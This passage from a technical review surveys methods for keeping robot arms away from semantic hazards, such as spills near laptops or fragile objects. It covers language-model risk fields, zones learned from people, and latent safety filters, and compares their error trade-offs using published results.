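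For each point, the software blends the weights into a single weight, w, according to the point's direction from the nearest part of the object's surface. Directly above the laptop, only the upward weight counts. At a point 3 cm beyond the laptop's edge and 4 cm higher, the sideways weight counts for three sevenths and the upward weight for four sevenths.

Next, the software measures the straight-line distance to the object and the path distance, which is the length of the shortest route that avoids obstacles. Their ratio is the shielding factor:

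$$A = \frac{d_{\text{straight}}}{d_{\text{path}}}$$

It equals 1 when nothing is in the way, falls as the detour gets longer, and is 0 when there is no route at all. The cost is then

$$V = \phi(Aw)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{\text{path}}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \phi(u) = 50u + 999{,}950\,u^{200}$$

The term with the 200th power is tiny unless u is close to 1, where it makes the cost so large that it works almost like a prohibition. The software sums V over all objects in the scene.

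Lee and colleagues calculated the cost at one point above a laptop, with and without a table acting as a shelf between the point and the laptop. They used an upward weight of 0.99999 and a σ of 0.15 m.

| | No shelf | Shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 0.230 m | 0.230 m |
| Path distance | 0.230 m | 0.395 m |
| Shielding factor A | 1 | 0.582 |
| φ(Aw) | about 998,000 | 29 |
| Decay with path distance | 0.309 | 0.031 |
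| Cost V | about 308,000 | 0.91 |

The longer path alone reduces the cost only tenfold, to about 31,000. The rest of the drop comes from multiplying the weight by A, which takes it out of the range where the 200th power matters.

This steepness could cause the robot to miss a hazard. If a small object under the cup makes the path just 12 mm longer than the straight line, A is about 0.95 and the cost falls from 308,000 to about 22, although a spill could still soak the keyboard. The exact weight the language model gives matters just as much. With no shelf, lowering it from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces φ from about 134,000 to 83.

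Lee and colleagues tested the field in planning on three simulated kitchen scenes from OopsieVerse. The arm had to carry a wine glass through a group of mostly fragile objects in one scene, a cup of water near a laptop in another, and a banana near a hot stove in the third. They compared a planner that only avoids collisions with one that also avoids the risk field. People had drawn a separate reference field for each scene, with risks between 0 and 1, but neither planner had access to these reference fields.

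| Scene | Mean risk, collision-only | Mean risk, with field | Highest risk, collision-only | Highest risk, with field | Increase in path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile objects | 0.654 | 0.014 | 0.850 | 0.153 | 94% |
| Laptop | 0.580 | 0.408 | 0.999 | 0.691 | 34% |
| Hot stove | 0.275 | 0.014 | 0.361 | 0.083 | 21% |

The laptop result is weaker partly because the reference field extends well beyond the laptop, so even the detour passes through some of it. In all three scenes, object positions came from the simulator and people assigned the labels, so the tests don't cover object-recognition errors. The results also measure exposure to a drawn risk field, and Lee and colleagues don't report whether any water spilled or anything was damaged.

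A separate check compared the language models' judgements with people's ratings of 30 pairs of objects. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-235B agreed with people about whether a pair was risky in 27, 28 and 29 cases respectively, and about single directions in 162, 165 and 171 of 180 cases. But this check only tested whether a weight is zero, and the cost depends heavily on how close the weight is to 1.

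Building the field for 20 objects in a cubic metre took 57 milliseconds on a graphics card with 2 cm cubes and 247 milliseconds with 1 cm cubes. Asking a language model about an unfamiliar pair took about 2.1 seconds, but after that the answer is available almost instantly. A robot could therefore keep the field up to date while it works, as long as unfamiliar objects don't appear too suddenly.

### Learning zones from people

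A robot can also infer hazards from the routes people take. If someone always carries a cup around the laptop although the direct route is shorter, the direct route probably breaks a rule. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* describes a family of methods that infer constraints this way. These methods usually assume that the demonstrator takes the best route the hidden rules allow, so a person who detours out of habit would create a needless keep-out zone.

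In *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) instead learn from videos and need no examples of accidents. They recorded seven short videos of a person safely moving objects around other objects on a table. Software measures the distance between the two objects in each frame and calculates how often it was below each value. A language model separately estimates how likely the pair is to be safe at any distance. The safety score is the product of these two numbers.

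Suppose the person held a cup within 20 cm of a stove 10 percent of the time, and the language model's estimate is 0.5. The score at 20 cm is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and a score that low means high risk. If the estimate is 0, the score is 0 even across the room. Chen and colleagues found this too cautious, so they raise the estimate with distance. At 1 m, an estimate of 0 becomes 0.39.

The combined score matched people's preferences better than either part alone. But it treats any distance closer than the person ever came as unsafe, even if the person stayed farther away only because there was plenty of room. It also produces a risk value for each pixel of an image, which a planner has to project into the workspace. Lee and colleagues point out that it doesn't account for shielding.

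The most direct method is for a person to tell the robot which areas to avoid. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) had a mobile robot respond to instructions such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". An object detector draws a box around whatever matches the words, and the software uses depth readings to project the box onto the floor. It then adds this area to the forbidden region and updates a reachability filter, starting from the previous solution to save time.

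The wording of the instruction has a large effect on the zone's size. In a simulated home gym, the instruction to avoid the "floormat and weights" produced a zone with 0.83 times the true area, while the vaguer "exercise station" produced one with 4.04 times the true area, which covered most of the room. The update only adds to the forbidden region, so a mistaken box stays forbidden. For an arm, the software would also need the zone's height, and a rule about water would have to stop applying once the arm puts the cup down.

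### Filters that learn failures from images

A latent safety filter works from camera images instead of drawing a region in the workspace. Its world model, a neural network, compresses the images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action will change that state. People label images that show failures, and a classifier learns to recognise failures from the latent state. The filter then applies the reachability method described earlier to the world model's predictions and overrides actions that would make failure unavoidable.

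*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* introduced this method and tested it on an arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. A policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and only one Skittle fell in three of those four. The filter didn't change the result for a better policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

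The filter still worked with a bag of a different colour, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. The classifier may well have recognised a spill, but the world model had never learned how those bags move.

In a simulated test, the arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. It was allowed to touch and tilt them, so a keep-out zone would have made the task impossible. The filter cut the share of attempts with a toppled block from 36 to 20 percent. In one sequence, the filter classified the situation as unsafe at step 14, before the blocks finished falling at step 28.

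A world model can also predict a good outcome for an action its training data didn't cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe, a method that trains several predictors and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure. The table gives results from 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three. The method in the last row uses a cruder measure of disagreement, which doesn't separate a lack of training data from ordinary randomness.

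| Filter | Safe success | Failed | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, cruder measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the ordinary filter, but it intervened about five times as often and left more attempts unfinished. The cruder measure reduced failures slightly more, but the arm finished fewer attempts safely than with no filter. When a real arm played Jenga, the tower also collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes adjusting the level of caution during operation, based on how wrong the model's recent predictions were.

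An ordinary latent filter covers only the failures in its training labels. *AnySafe* (2025) describes one that takes an image of the situation to avoid, so engineers don't have to retrain it for each new hazard. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses an instruction instead, such as "avoid the wine bottle". In a simulated task, its camera-based filter cut collisions with the named objects from 76 to 46 percent of attempts, but task success fell from 100 to 40 percent.

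They also tested whether the filter distinguished between objects by steering the arm toward a named object and then toward an unnamed one. With familiar objects, the arm touched the named one in 26 percent of attempts and the unnamed one in 74 percent. With new objects, the figures were 52 and 60 percent, so the instruction made little difference.

### Two kinds of error

With any of these methods, a robot that misses a hazard acts as if the hazard weren't there. A needless zone can stop the task if it is a hard limit, or just lengthen the route if it is a cost. The table compares the methods.

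| Method | Needed beforehand | Effect of a needless zone | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with barrier functions | Labelled 3D map, robot model | Blocks the movement | The gripper stays out of the zones the model named, if the map and control are accurate |
| Risk field | 3D map, labels, weights for each pair | Longer route | None for the risk, since it is only a cost |
| Human videos | Safe recordings, language-model estimates | Longer route when used as a cost | None |
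| Spoken or typed instruction | A person who notices the hazard, an object detector | Blocks the area | Covers the area the detector marked, if the robot model is accurate |
| Latent filter | Recordings of failures, labels | Overrides safe actions | At most a statistical limit on certain errors |

A barrier function's guarantee covers only the zones it is given. If a language model has a 99 percent chance of finding each hazard and misses are independent, it will find all ten hazards in a kitchen about 90 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent, the arm can still cause harm even if the barrier function works perfectly.

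Statistical guarantees for latent filters are weaker still. Seo and colleagues can limit how often UNISafe treats familiar situations as unfamiliar, which limits false alarms but not missed hazards. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, limit missed hazards instead. They calibrated three filters to each accept about 2 percent of unsafe actions, then tested them on a simulated ball in a maze with a movable block. The filters differed in how the network that compresses camera images was trained.

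| Training of the image network | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, block hazards only | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| To predict the next state | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| To predict the next state and safety | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| To predict safety only | 16% | 3% | 72% |

All three stayed close to the 2 percent limit overall, because most hazards involved the walls. But the first network's latent state left out the block, so its filter accepted 15 percent of the actions that the block made unsafe. It also rejected many safe actions because it couldn't distinguish them from unsafe ones. With the third network, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter and had far fewer collisions. The 2 percent limit holds for random actions like those in the calibration data, and Mootz and colleagues haven't yet extended it to the actions a planner proposes.

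Better information can reduce both errors, as the third network did, but changing only the threshold usually reduces one and increases the other. On the block-lifting task, the researchers also tried a filter based on the estimated risk of failure. Halving the allowed risk reduced failures only from 28 to 22 percent, while unfinished attempts rose from 4 to 70 percent.

Tabbara and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested how well eleven vision-language models could tell from images whether an arm had disturbed a forbidden object. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56 percent of failures and 95 percent of harmless scenes, so a filter that relied on it would miss nearly half of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 86 percent of failures but only 36 percent of harmless scenes, so a filter that relied on it would flag most harmless scenes as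 failures.

It seems sensible to match the type of limit to the hazard. A hard zone suits a knife near a person, because overlooking the hazard is much worse than a delay. A cost suits an uncertain risk to a book, because the arm can still cross the area if it has no other route. When a hard zone blocks the whole task, the robot can ask someone whether the zone is real. Similarly, the system by Wu and colleagues calls for human help after a plan fails three inspections.
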